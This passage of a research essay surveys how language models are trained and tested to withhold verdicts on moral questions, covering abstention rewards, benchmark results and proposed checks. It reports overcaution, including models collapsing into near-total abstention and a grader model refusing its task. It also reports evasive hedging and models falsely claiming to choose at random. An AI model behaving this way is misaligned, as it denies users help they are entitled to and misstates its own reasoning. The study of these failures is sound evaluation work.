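For Qwen this is $1 - 45.23/58.03$, or 22%, and the four models together give a range of 19–26%. A baseline that McElfresh and colleagues fitted to the same survey points to a similar figure. It flips at a fixed rate $q$, otherwise picks a patient at random, and has an average log-likelihood of −1.07 per answer. Solving

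$$q\ln q + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{2} = -1.07$$

gives a $q$ of about 22% among the 106 people who flipped at least once, which is 18% across all 132. (A rate of 45% also solves the equation, but the accuracies rule it out.)

With a human flip rate of 22%, a model that flipped at random would misplace 78% of its flips. The fine-tuned models misplaced somewhat more than 60%, so they probably did better than chance, but their flips were less than twice as likely as random ones to match a person's.

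The best possible result is harder to work out because the second survey showed different pairs to different people. The first survey showed everyone the same 15 pairs, so it can serve as a stand-in. A predictor given the exact split of votes on each pair, but not who is answering, could either always give the pair's most common answer or answer at random in the same proportions as the votes.

| Predictor | Flips where the person chose a patient | Human flips missed |
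|---|---|---|
| Flips at random, 30% of the time | 70% | 70% |
| Answers in proportion to the votes on each pair | 65% | 65% |
| Gives the most common answer on each pair | 44–48% | 77–87% |
| Fine-tuned models, on the second survey | over 60% | over 75% |

(The ranges in the third row depend on how the predictor treats one pair where the coin tied for first place.)

Even with perfect knowledge of the group, a predictor that gives the most common answer misses at least three-quarters of the flips, because the coin is the most common answer on only one or two pairs. A predictor that answers in proportion to the votes misplaces about 65% of its flips. The fine-tuned models' two main error rates are therefore compatible with having learned the group's behaviour quite well. The two surveys used different pairs, so this comparison can't show that the models did as well as possible.

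A model could avoid some of the misses if it had data on the person answering. Dickerson and colleagues also trained a separate small network for each person on 20 of their answers, and it predicted 76.09% of that person's other 20. The network trained on everyone's answers reached 66.56% on a different split of the data, so individual differences may account for around ten points. Language models made poor use of the same information when it was in the prompt. Given 20 of a person's earlier choices, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 47.23% to 54.32%, but GPT-4o fell from 47.51% to 44.48%.

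A model that answers the public needs to learn which choices people in general hesitate over, not which individual will flip a coin. To test whether it has learned this, a developer could show the same pairs to many people and compare the share who flip with the probability the model assigns to "Flip a coin". Dickerson and colleagues suggest that training may need to match the distribution of human choices instead of single answers.

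The improvement in accuracy is weak evidence that the models learned to withhold verdicts. If people chose to flip a coin 26% of the time and Qwen matched a quarter of those choices, they would account for 6.5 points of its 65.83% accuracy. At least two-thirds of its 20-point improvement would then have come from agreeing with people about which patient to choose. Because the training labels recorded individual people's decisions to flip a coin, the models learned to imitate people's reluctance to choose, whatever its cause, and were not taught to recognise verdicts that change with framing.

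### Teaching "I don't know" by example

Outside ethics, the simplest way to train a model to abstain is to show it questions with "I don't know" as the correct answer. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a version of this method, R-Tuning, as a comparison in *TruthRL*. They sampled 256 answers to each training question from the model. If none was right, they replaced the reference answer with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the model on the revised set.

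They tested this and several other kinds of training on four sets of factual questions. The table gives the averages when the models had no documents to consult. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates of right and wrong answers.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 75% |
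| Fine-tuned with "I don't know" | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
| Separate reward for abstaining | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 73% |
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% | 79% |
| Fine-tuned with "I don't know" | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 54% |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 71% |
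| Separate reward for abstaining | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 41% |

Training on the "I don't know" examples made Llama withhold answers much more often, and its wrong answers fell from 53.1% of questions to 33.5%. Its right answers fell in nearly the same proportion, so the answers it still gave were no more reliable than before. Qwen became more selective, but it lost more than half of its right answers. Wei and colleagues say this kind of training tends to make models too cautious.

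The method also labels questions by what one model gets wrong. That is reasonable for "no verdict", but "indeterminate" labels must still come from testing people. A moral version would also need many clear cases with definite verdicts. Without them, the model could reduce its training loss by giving the new answer to anything that sounds like a moral dilemma.

### Separate rewards for abstaining and being wrong

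In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Giving 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else penalizes "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues instead give 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

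They trained the model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method that He and colleagues modified. Within each group of responses to a question, GRPO makes those with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If a group contains one abstention and one mistake, both get −1 under the two-way reward, so neither is above average and the model learns nothing from the group. Under the three-way reward, the abstention gets 0 and the mistake gets −1, so training favours the abstention. If the group also contains a right answer, that answer gets 1 and training favours it over both.

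The same reward can therefore encourage abstention on one question and discourage it on another. Wei and colleagues observed that abstentions became more common in groups with no right answer and less common in groups that contained one. Under the two-way reward, the model soon stopped abstaining almost entirely.

Training with the three-way reward cut Llama's wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5%, while its right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. With retrieved documents, its wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8% and its right answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4%. Without documents, the reward also lowered Qwen's right answers, but by far less than training on "I don't know" examples did.

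Wei and colleagues also explored a variant that gives 1 point for abstaining on questions the model never answered correctly in its sampled attempts. A similar rule would suit an indeterminate class, giving 1 point for answering "indeterminate" on items with that label. The labels have to be right, because reinforcement learning will train the model towards a wrong label as strongly as a right one.

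### When a model learns always to abstain

A heavy penalty for mistakes can remove useful answers along with the bad ones. Consider a model that is right on 60% of items, with 1 point for a right verdict, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If it answers everything, its average score is

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6.$$

If a model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, each answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the model loses 0.6 points on average every time it answers. Its best policy is never to answer, so training will reduce its error rate to zero but make it useless.

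The outcome changes if the model can tell which items it is more likely to get right. Suppose it is 90% likely to be right on half of the items and 30% likely on the other half, which still averages 60%. Answering an item in the first half earns 0.6 on average, and answering one in the second half loses 1.8. If the model answers only the first half, it averages 0.3 over all items, which is better than never answering.

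Training may not find that policy, even when the model has the information it needs. Early on, the model's decision to answer may not depend on its uncertainty. If training shifts its willingness to answer on all items together, the losses on the hard half outweigh the gains on the easy half, and it answers less often on both. It can then get stuck abstaining, even if it would get 90% of the easy items right. Once it abstains in 99% of its attempts, a group of eight responses will consist entirely of abstentions 92% of the time. All eight then have the same reward, so GRPO gets no training signal from them.

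Starting with a lighter penalty makes this less likely. With a penalty of 1, answering everything earns 0.2 on average, so abstaining everywhere is no longer the easy way to improve. The model can first learn to abstain on the harder half of the questions, where answers lose 0.4 on average, and the developer can raise the penalty later. He and colleagues found that GRPO's division by the standard deviation can hide the size of the penalty, so the developer needs to correct for that before a heavier penalty can have its intended effect.

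After training with the three-way reward, Qwen abstained on almost all of MuSiQue, Wei and colleagues' hardest set of questions. Before training, it answered only 7.9% of them correctly. Afterwards it attempted just 8.9% and got 3.6% of the full set right. Its score under that reward was −1.7 points per 100 questions, slightly worse than if it had never answered. Abstaining this often may be the right policy on such hard questions, but it would be a failure on moral questions if many of them had stable, widely accepted answers.

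An indeterminate class adds another way to collapse, because the model can settle on a claim instead of silence. With the costs used earlier ($c = 0.25$ and $b = 0.4$), a correct "indeterminate" earns 1 point and a mistaken one loses 0.6. If a share $p$ of the training items have that label, always answering "indeterminate" earns

$$p - 0.6(1-p),$$

which is above zero when $p$ is more than 37.5%. Indeterminate items are scarce, so a developer might be tempted to fill half the training set with them. A model could then earn 0.2 points per item by saying that nothing settles any moral question. Setting the penalty for a mistaken "indeterminate" at 3 points changes that average to −1 and removes the incentive.

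### Training that discourages abstention

Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, which a program can check, without a separate reward for abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how this training affects abstention. It evaluated 20 models on 20 datasets, with over 35,000 questions that call for abstention because, for example, they leave out a necessary fact, rest on a false premise or have no known answer.

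Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average across two comparisons, each between a reasoning model and the ordinary model it was built on. The reasoning models were DeepSeek R1 Distill, built on Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1, built on Qwen 2.5 32B. Comparing models this way is a strength of the design because it holds the original training constant. But two pairs are few and these models are now old, so the result is better evidence about this kind of training than about current systems.

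Tülu 3's developers released a copy of the models after each stage of training, so researchers can see how each stage affected abstention. Learning from example responses and from human preferences mostly increased abstention, except on questions that lacked necessary context. The final stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, reduced abstention. When Kirichenko and colleagues let another model, s1.1, reason for up to 4,096 tokens (pieces of text) instead of 512, its accuracy rose but its abstention stayed flat or worsened. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

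The reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for correctness teach models to sound definite. That fits Wei and colleagues' experiment, in which a binary reward eliminated nearly all abstention. A system prompt describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without making their abstentions much less accurate, so some of the lost behaviour can be recovered without retraining.

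Moral questions are only a small part of this evidence, because the benchmark's 24% figure averages MoralChoice with many factual and mathematical datasets. The benchmark also counts replies that express uncertainty or add caveats as abstentions, so "Program A is probably right, though it's a hard case" could count even though it gives a verdict. A second language model scored the replies and agreed with human annotations 88% of the time. To learn whether reasoning training has made a model worse at using "indeterminate", a developer will have to compare the same model before and after that training, on moral items with separate labels for "indeterminate" and "no verdict".

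### Training for stable verdicts instead

A developer could try to train a model to give the same verdict however a question is framed. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) show how much more stable verdicts can become without better judgement. They trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue about 156 dilemmas taken from classic novels. A logic solver checked that the two duties in each dilemma conflicted, so that the model couldn't satisfy both with a compromise.

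The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt from an assigned ethical perspective, such as utilitarianism or care ethics. It then judged every pair of arguments in both orders, and a preference that reversed with the order counted as a tie. Arguments that won more comparisons earned a higher reward. The reward was for argument quality, so any stability in the model's moral verdicts was a by-product.

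On the high-ambiguity scenarios in MoralChoice, reversing the order of the two options changed 14.3% of the original model's verdicts and 6.6% of the trained model's. The trained model also recognised ambiguity slightly more often (19.1% against 16.0%), so it didn't reduce reversals by ignoring hard cases. It wrote much more directly, using "must" and "should" more often. Both models answered with some randomness, so part of the fall in reversals could come from the trained model answering less randomly rather than being less sensitive to order.

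The improvement didn't extend to changes in who told the story. On a set of everyday conflicts, the original model sided with the narrator in 45.3% of cases and the trained model in 44.0%. The trained model also accepted the user's framing more often, in 7.5% of posts compared with 5.2%. Its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It became more sensitive to order when judging other people's arguments, reversing its preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from about 30%.

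A model can therefore become steadier under one kind of framing and remain just as unstable under another. Option order is a convenient training target because developers can vary it automatically, but the Reddit experiment suggests that the narrator's point of view is a serious source of instability in everyday moral questions. A developer who trains on reversed options should test the model on stories retold from the other party's side.

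Putting four worked examples in the prompt worked better than training on some of these measures. With examples chosen for the purpose, the original model changed only 2.1% of its verdicts when the order was reversed, and it sided with the narrator in 26.8% of cases. But it called 32 of the 587 low-ambiguity scenarios irresolvable, compared with 5 before, and accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also tried arbitrary examples. With these, the model changed 4.3% of its verdicts when the order was reversed, but still sided with the narrator in 48.8% of cases. So the content of the examples seems to matter more for reducing bias toward the narrator than for reducing the effect of order.

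A developer who rewards consistency directly also needs target verdicts, since a model that calls every act wrong is perfectly consistent. For many items, the developer can use the verdict that people give regardless of framing. For example, if people give the same verdict whether the narrator is the husband or the wife, the developer can train the model to give that verdict in both versions.

The disease item has no such target, because people's own answers reverse with the wording. For items like this, the developer can instead train the model to withhold a verdict consistently. The model would earn points only if it answers "indeterminate" or "no verdict" under both the "saved" and the "die" wording, and would lose points if it abstains under one and recommends a program under the other.

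## Checking for overuse, underuse and evasive hedging

A model that has learned to answer "indeterminate" to both wordings of the disease item may start giving the same answer when asked whether torturing a person for fun is wrong. It may also keep recommending Program A when the wording differs slightly from the training examples. A developer has to check for both failures. The answer format can affect the result as much as the training does. Across experiments, models abstain on anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the questions.

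### Opposite results from two designs

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 language models which of two conflicting values, such as privacy and security, should take priority. The models could pick either value, say that both deserve equal weight, or say that it depends or that they couldn't decide. Each model got 1,200 questions, which covered every pairing of 16 values in both orders, with five versions of the question. The share of answers that picked neither value ranged from 48.2% to 100% across the models.

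Policy questions produced nearly the opposite result. *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) used issues on which a reasonable person could take either side and members of the same political camp often disagree, such as the legal status of sex work and the future of nuclear power. Both large and small models rarely declared themselves neutral. Their answers were often incoherent, but when they took a stance, it was remarkably similar across models.

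One design uses questions like "Privacy or security?", which give no facts about who wants the information or what the threat is, so "it depends" is a sensible reply. The other uses policy questions, which at least specify what is being decided.

The two experiments also differ in how they let a model avoid taking a side. Mahajan and colleagues offered two explicit options for this. Nikolaev used a five-point scale running from one stance to the other, on which the only neutral answer is indifference. A model can't use that scale to say that the right policy depends on the country, or that it can't decide. If it leans slightly to one side, it can choose the answer next to the middle, whereas in Mahajan and colleagues' experiment it would have had to give one value priority. A model could therefore, without contradicting itself, answer "it depends" to most value comparisons and almost never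 claim indifference about policy.

Mahajan and colleagues also gave models 3,000 concrete dilemmas facing an AI system, each with two possible actions, and offered the four kinds of answer. The Llama models mostly picked an action. The Mistral-3-8B variants withheld a verdict on nearly all the dilemmas, and Gemma-3-4B called the actions equal about 70% of the time. Adding detail therefore doesn't make every model give a verdict, even when the models are offered the same answers.

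None of these rates measures "indeterminate" in the strict sense. The fourth answer combined "it depends", which suggests that more facts would settle the matter, with "I cannot decide", which describes the model. "Equal" is the claim that the small-improvement test often refutes. The two neutral answers also came last in every version of the question, so a tendency to favor or avoid late options could have raised or lowered the rate. Mahajan and colleagues removed the randomness from the models' answers, so a rerun would give the same results, but the answers might still change if the options were reordered.

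More evidence points towards underuse. *MillStone* (2025) found that most of the nine models it tested rarely refused to take a position when asked their view on a controversial issue. Untrained models almost never chose to flip a coin to decide between kidney patients. However, models that read Reddit posts without instructions withheld far more verdicts than models told to give one.

A model can also rate a choice as hard and still make it firmly. In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu gave four models from April 2025 60 trials in total, covering business and personal choices. In one, a chief executive can afford either safer working conditions in a factory or less pollution from it. The models rated such conflicts between two moral values much harder than conflicts between a moral value and profit (4.69 against 2.30 on average), yet they chose with more certainty than people do.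 People tend to split about evenly between the two options, though that doesn't show that each person is torn. These results suggest that a model's rating of a question's difficulty won't show whether it will withhold a verdict.

Developers should run the check in the format that users will see. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same scenarios both on a five-point scale with "neutral" in the middle and in an open question. In a small comparison with four people on 20 scenarios, no model differed significantly from the people on the scale, but nine of the eleven did in their open answers, mostly by endorsing restrictions on rights more often.

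Classifying open answers adds errors. Two people sorting 100 answers into five categories agreed exactly on only 56%, though they were within one category on 95%. Samway and colleagues first tried using Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader, but it refused the task more than half the time. They then used GPT-4.1 to classify the full set. If a developer's software recorded such refusals by the grader as "neutral", they would look like hedging by the model being tested.

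### Whether the model withholds on the right items

A model can answer "indeterminate" as often as people do overall but on the wrong items. Three measures help to catch this. *Precision* is the share of the model's "indeterminate" answers that fall on frame-unstable items. *Recall* is the share of frame-unstable items that get the answer "indeterminate". The third measure is the rate of "indeterminate" answers on clear-case controls, which are items with stable, near-unanimous verdicts. This rate should be close to zero.

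A hypothetical test has 200 items. People's verdicts change with the framing on 40 of them. On another 60, people disagree with each other, but each person gives the same verdict in every frame. The other 100 are clear-case controls. People answer "indeterminate" 20% of the time, and so do two models.

| Items | Number | "Indeterminate" from model 1 | "Indeterminate" from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
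| Frame-unstable | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Stable but divided | 60 | 26 | 7 |
| Clear-case controls | 100 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 40 | 40 |

Model 1 has a precision and recall of 20%. Forty items chosen at random would include eight frame-unstable ones on average, so model 1 is no better than chance at finding them. It mostly answers "indeterminate" on controversial subjects. Model 2 scores 80% on both measures and answers "indeterminate" on 1% of the clear cases, compared with 6% for model 1. Both models would have passed a check that compared only their overall rates of "indeterminate" answers.

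Precision also depends on how common frame-unstable items are. Model 2 answers "indeterminate" on 8 of the 160 other items, or 5%. If only 2% of users' questions were frame-unstable and those rates stayed the same, its precision would be

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.80}{0.02 \times 0.80 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 25\%.$$

Three out of four users told that their question was indeterminate would have asked one on which people's verdicts are stable. A developer who fills a test with difficult dilemmas should adjust the results for how often such dilemmas come up in use before predicting how the model will behave there.

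The controls should resemble the difficult items. If the controls are all about torture and theft while the frame-unstable items are all about gambling with lives, a model can pass by answering "indeterminate" to every gamble. A better control keeps the disease scenario but changes the numbers so that one program saves all 800 people for certain. The number of controls also matters, because a model that never answers "indeterminate" on 100 of them could still do so on up to about 3% of such items, at 95% confidence.

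Scoring each answer separately can hide inconsistency. If recall is 80% under both the "saved" and "die" wordings, the model could be withholding a verdict under both on 80% of the items, or on as few as 60%. The developer should report the share of items that get "indeterminate" in every frame, and list plain "no verdict" answers in a separate column.

Hedging rates can also differ by topic. Samway and colleagues report that Javed and colleagues found models hedging at different rates when asked about the rights of different demographic groups. A model could have a good average rate and still affirm one group's rights plainly while calling another's a complicated question. The simplest check is to use pairs of control questions that differ only in the group they mention.

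Because instability doesn't prove indeterminacy, high precision and recall show only that the model withholds verdicts where wording affects people's judgement.

### What a neutral answer can leave in place

Offering a neutral option doesn't remove a model's bias. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) measured this with tests of social bias. In one of these, DiscrimEvalGen, a model is asked to choose which of two people should receive an advantage, such as a job, knowing only that one is a man and the other a woman. The researchers asked for 25 answers to each prompt, swapped the order of the two people, and then repeated the test with a third option, "Prefer not to answer".

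With that option available, Llama 3.1 70B used it 91.9% of the time on DiscrimEvalGen. Without it, the model chose the woman in about 89% of cases and the man in 11%. Qwen3-30B declined at nearly the same rate, 96.9%, but when it had to choose it split about 52 to 48. The abstention rates alone would suggest that the two models were equally impartial. (Even the near-even split is an average, and could hide opposite preferences in different scenarios.)

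Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that the neutral option has only a marginal effect on the models' preferences and rarely shifts them by more than 5 percentage points, but their figures don't support "rarely". The gap between the two groups changes by at least 5 points in 23 of the 50 cases they report (ten models on five benchmarks). Fifteen of those 23 are on DiscrimEvalGen and BBQ, the two benchmarks where models declined most often.

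Most of the changes on those two benchmarks were reductions, but a reduction doesn't show that the model became fairer. When every answer to a prompt is neutral, the researchers count that prompt as perfectly balanced. Take a model that declines every time in 80% of the scenarios and picks the woman every time in the other 20%. Its reported gap is

$$0.80 \times 0 + 0.20 \times 100 = 20 \text{ points},$$

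although all its definite answers favoured women. The scoring pulls the gap towards zero whenever a model declines a lot, and some gaps stayed large anyway. One model declined 85.1% of the BBQ questions and its gap still rose, from 32.6 to 37.2 points. So the results are good evidence that abstaining and having a strong lean can go together, and poor evidence about how much the option changes the lean.

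On the other three benchmarks, all eight of the large changes were increases. These increases, though they look bad, would occur if models declined to answer where their preference was weak and answered where it was strong. Any preference between the sexes is unjustified when sex is the only information, but on moral questions a developer would want a model to withhold its weak verdicts and keep its strong ones.

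Mahajan and colleagues found indirect evidence that Llama 3.1 405B gave neutral answers where its preferences were weak. They ranked 16 values by how often each model preferred them in abstract comparisons, and compared that ranking with the values behind the model's forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the abstract comparisons offered neutral answers and the researchers dropped the comparisons on which the model used them. If the model had used neutral answers at random, dropping those comparisons should not have raised the correlation so much. The evidence is only indirect because offering neutral answers may also have changed the model's other answers.

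Claims to be choosing at random also need checking, because the model may be giving its usual verdict. When models said they were picking at random, Marcuzzi and colleagues checked whether they picked the same person after the order changed. A random choice would match half the time, but Llama 3.1 70B picked the same person 89.8% of the time on DiscrimEvalGen. The researchers found these claims with a crude keyword search, but most models' choices also stayed lopsided when they were told to answer at random.

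A lean can also affect other parts of a reply. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), language models played users who were supposed to be neutral about some attribute. Changing the attribute still shifted their other choices in 37.7% to 76.3% of test cases, depending on the model. The tests didn't involve moral questions, but a model that declines to judge an act could similarly favour one side in the facts it mentions.

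### How a model could learn to hedge

Nobody seems to have trained models on moral questions to see whether evasive hedging emerges. The available explanations rest on simple arithmetic and results from other tasks.

A model may overuse abstention because its training never penalises it. If a wrong verdict loses a point and a right one earns no more than an abstention, abstaining is at least as good as answering on every item, including the clear cases. Rewarding right answers reduces the problem but doesn't always remove it, as happened with Wei and colleagues' Qwen model on the hardest factual questions. The same could happen on moral questions if the only feedback comes from complaints, because users are more likely to report a verdict that offends them than an answer that says nothing.

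Raters may also prefer balanced replies. Suppose they give a balanced reply 8 points out of 10 whatever the question, a verdict they share 9 points, and a verdict they reject 3. If a share $p$ of raters agree with the verdict, its average score is

$$9p + 3(1-p),$$

which is above 8 only when more than 83% of them agree. Training on these ratings would teach the model to hedge on everything less popular than that. The numbers are invented, but any similar pattern of ratings makes hedging depend on disagreement between people and leaves framing out of it.

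*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes standards, written by experts, for judging whether a model's reply is approximately neutral. They require the reply to present normative questions in a balanced way, without steering the reader. A developer who applied that rule to every moral question would penalise a model for condemning torture. The same standards also guard against some kinds of evasion. They treat refusing to engage with a perspective the user requested as a failure of neutrality, and they accept talk of "nuance" only when the content is complex enough to need it. The standards show what graders may look for, but nobody has reported what a model trained on them learns. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, the training stage that used human preferences mostly increased abstention. This is consistent with graders rewarding hedging, but it doesn't show that the extra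 abstentions were evasive.

A model might instead learn to recognise controversial topics. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) proposes that a model's answer on a controversial topic should win approval from as many people as possible on each side, in equal proportions. That is a reasonable aim for abortion, where there are sides an evaluator can poll. The disease item has no lasting sides, because so many people's choices depend on the wording. A model trained to spot controversy could therefore answer the disease question confidently and hedge on abortion, whether or not people's verdicts on abortion depend on wording.

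The evidence on this last explanation is mixed. Nikolaev found little neutrality, which counts against the idea that models simply withhold verdicts on divisive topics, but he asked them for a position. According to *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), models wrote balanced answers to questions on which people disagree, then took definite sides when they judged other answers. In moral dilemmas, the judges often reasoned from the number of lives saved. Models may hedge on controversial topics when they write essay-like replies but not when they are asked to choose.

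To check whether a model is responding to controversy instead of instability, a developer could test it on two kinds of items. Some should divide people but have stable verdicts, and others should provoke no public argument but have verdicts that change with the framing. If the model answers "indeterminate" to 60% of the divisive, stable items and 10% of the uncontroversial, unstable ones, it has learned to respond to controversy. This comparison is a proposal, and no published experiment appears to have made it.

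### Tests for evasive hedging

Few ready-made tests exist. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Fifty-two compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer and 28 checked whether verdicts were consistent, but only three tested whether a model could tell when it needed more information.

**Forcing a choice.** After the model answers "indeterminate", the developer asks the same question again in several frames, each in a fresh conversation, and allows only definite verdicts. If the verdict changes from frame to frame, withholding it was justified. If it never changes, the model may have withheld a stable verdict. With two possible verdicts and eight frames, a model that chose at random would be wrongly flagged 0.8% of the time if all eight verdicts had to match, and 7% of the time if seven matching verdicts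 were enough.

The order of the answers also has to vary, or a model's habit of favouring a certain position or wording can be mistaken for a moral judgement. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, attributes this well-known bias to how the answers are presented rather than to shifts in moral judgement. Reasoning also changes the result. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B's gap between women and men on DiscrimEvalGen was 77 points when it reasoned step by step and 24 when it answered directly. The forced question should therefore allow as much reasoning as the original one did.

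A stable forced choice doesn't prove evasion, however. A model may have a slight preference and a good reason for not acting on it, as people seemed to with the two kidney patients who differed by one drink a week. So when the choice is stable, the developer should read the model's explanation for withholding an answer. Marcuzzi and colleagues ran the most similar test, on social bias, but the test remains a proposal for moral items.

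A developer can also reframe a moral question, keep "indeterminate" available as an answer, and check whether the model still gives it. The closest existing test is *VAL-Bench* (2025), which contains 115,000 pairs of prompts about controversial issues drawn from Wikipedia, with each pair worded to draw out opposing stances. Another language model judged whether the two replies consistently expressed either a neutral position or the same specific one. Consistency ranged from about 10% to about 80%, and only the Claude models reached high levels. A model that stayed neutral on everything would get full marks, so distinguishing a careful model from an evasive one would require separate scores for consistent neutrality and consistent verdicts, along with control questions with clear answers.

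A developer can test for overuse by telling the model that the penalty for needless abstention has increased, then checking whether the new verdicts stay the same across frames. A drop in "indeterminate" answers isn't suspicious in itself, since any model that weighs penalties should abstain less when the penalty for abstaining rises. Suppose a model goes from 40 "indeterminate" answers to 15. If 20 of the 25 new verdicts are the same in every frame, the model was probably withholding stable verdicts. If 20 of them change with the frame, the original answers were right and the larger penalty has made the model worse.

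This test also helps show what a model means by "indeterminate". A penalty can't affect whether a question has an answer, so a model that is nearly certain that nothing settles the question should keep saying so when the penalty changes. He et al. varied the stated target on factual and mathematical benchmarks and found that abstention rose with it, but no published experiment seems to have done this with moral questions.

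**Asking what the answer depends on.** "It depends" is informative only if the model specifies what the answer depends on. If the model answers that whether Darryl may look away for 32 seconds depends on how safe the park is, the developer can add in the next prompt that the park is fenced and has no pond. If the model had a real reason to withhold a verdict, it should now be able to give one, or at least explain what other information it needs. If it answers "it depends" whatever facts the developer supplies, it is using the phrase to avoid answering.

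Someone has to read open replies to tell evasive hedging from reasonable answers. In *D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday value dilemmas, researchers examined 100 replies that matched none of the listed options. Sixty-two passed the decision to formal channels, such as the police or the courts, and the other 38 made general moral statements without saying what to do. The researchers interpreted the first group as avoiding risk and responsibility. That is probably true of some, but calling the police is sometimes the right decision, and it wasn't among the listed options. The second group looks more like evasive hedging.

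The consideration named in an answer also may not determine the verdict. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of the 16 values into its instructions, with a direction to follow the order strictly when values conflicted. This rarely made the models' choices in the dilemmas match their rankings better, and for many models the match got worse. They note that a similar method had worked much better in earlier research with three values (an improvement of about 23%) than with six (about 4%). If a model's answer gives privacy as the deciding consideration, the developer should vary how much privacy is at stake and check whether the verdict changes.

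### Declining openly

Sometimes a model has a stable verdict but its developer doesn't want it to share that verdict. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose published principles supplied the 16 values in *Mind the Gap*, both allow for this. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them not to be deliberately vague, but lets them openly decline to share a view on questions that divide informed people because of their values. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks for an objective point of view by default, with a fair account of the main positions where people disagree. Both provisions concern disagreement between people, so they apply easily to abortion but less obviously to the disease item.

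The argument for withholding verdicts on such questions starts from the number of people a model reaches. A friend who gives an opinion on assisted dying influences one person, who knows the friend and can argue back, while a model may give the same opinion to millions. Many of them may defer to it. Hubbard and colleagues cite a finding that Americans rated GPT-4o's ethical advice as slightly more moral and trustworthy than that of *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* advice column. If people are entitled to reach their own conclusions about how to live, a widely used model should help them think without giving them a verdict.

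Respecting someone's judgement can also mean telling them what one thinks and why, so that they can look for flaws in the reasoning. People ask for advice because they want to hear a view, and a model that only lists considerations for an exhausted daughter deciding about her father's care may leave her no better off. The argument from scale, which warns that millions of people would hear the same verdict, is strongest where the user has time to think and no single fact would settle the matter. It is weak on clear cases, because there is no risk in millions of people hearing the same verdict on those.

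Whichever side is right, the argument supports abstaining but not answering "indeterminate". A model that withholds a stable verdict out of respect for the user should say so. It could openly say, "People disagree deeply about this, and I'd rather help you think it through than tell you what to conclude." Saying "There is no answer to this" would misreport its reasons, and perhaps be false about morality too. A forced choice would reveal a stable verdict behind either reply, but only the second is evasive. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) takes a similarly limited view of outright refusal, treating it as one of several ways to approximate neutrality. For its test questions, refusal was the desired response only when the question was highly harmful.

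### A bare label or a conditional answer

A program can easily count the bare answer "indeterminate", compare it across frames or pass the item to a human reviewer, but the answer does little for the person who asked. Venugopal points out that a refusal asserts nothing false about the options and introduces no hidden preference, but also leaves the user without a decision. He argues that this isn't always a failure, because the user may have asked for a decision that the stated facts don't support.

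A conditional answer gives the user more. If a user asks whether a company should put profit or its employees' well-being first, a model can say which choice follows if the owners care most about financial return and which follows if they care most about the staff. When the user needs a decision, Venugopal would let the model recommend one as long as it states the assumption behind it. He supports this proposal with examples but reports no experiment on whether users find such answers more helpful.

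A conditional answer to the disease item could be: "If only the expected number of survivors matters, the programs are equal. If you want to be certain of saving some people, choose A. If a chance of saving everyone is worth the risk of saving no one, choose B." This answer works under both wordings because none of its conditions depends on whether the question describes lives saved or deaths. It also lets the user see that the wording had influenced them. The model could make this explicit by restating the programs in the wording the user didn't use.

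The developer can test whether the model's later recommendations are consistent with this answer. If the user replies that certainty matters most, the model should recommend A under both wordings. If it recommends A under "saved" and B under "die" after the user has given the same priority both times, the framing still affects it. Mahajan and colleagues had trouble getting models to follow a stated ranking, which suggests that models may fail this test.

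Conditional answers can also be evasive. For example, "If you think it's wrong, don't do it" gives the user no guidance. A model can also steer the user by leaving out a condition, such as by never mentioning that the two programs save the same number of people on average. Other answers add conditions where none are needed. Telling someone that torture for fun is acceptable "if you value your own enjoyment above other people's suffering" accurately describes what follows from that preference, but it treats a settled question as open. Evaluators should therefore count needless conditions as well as needless uses of "indeterminate" in the clear-case controls.

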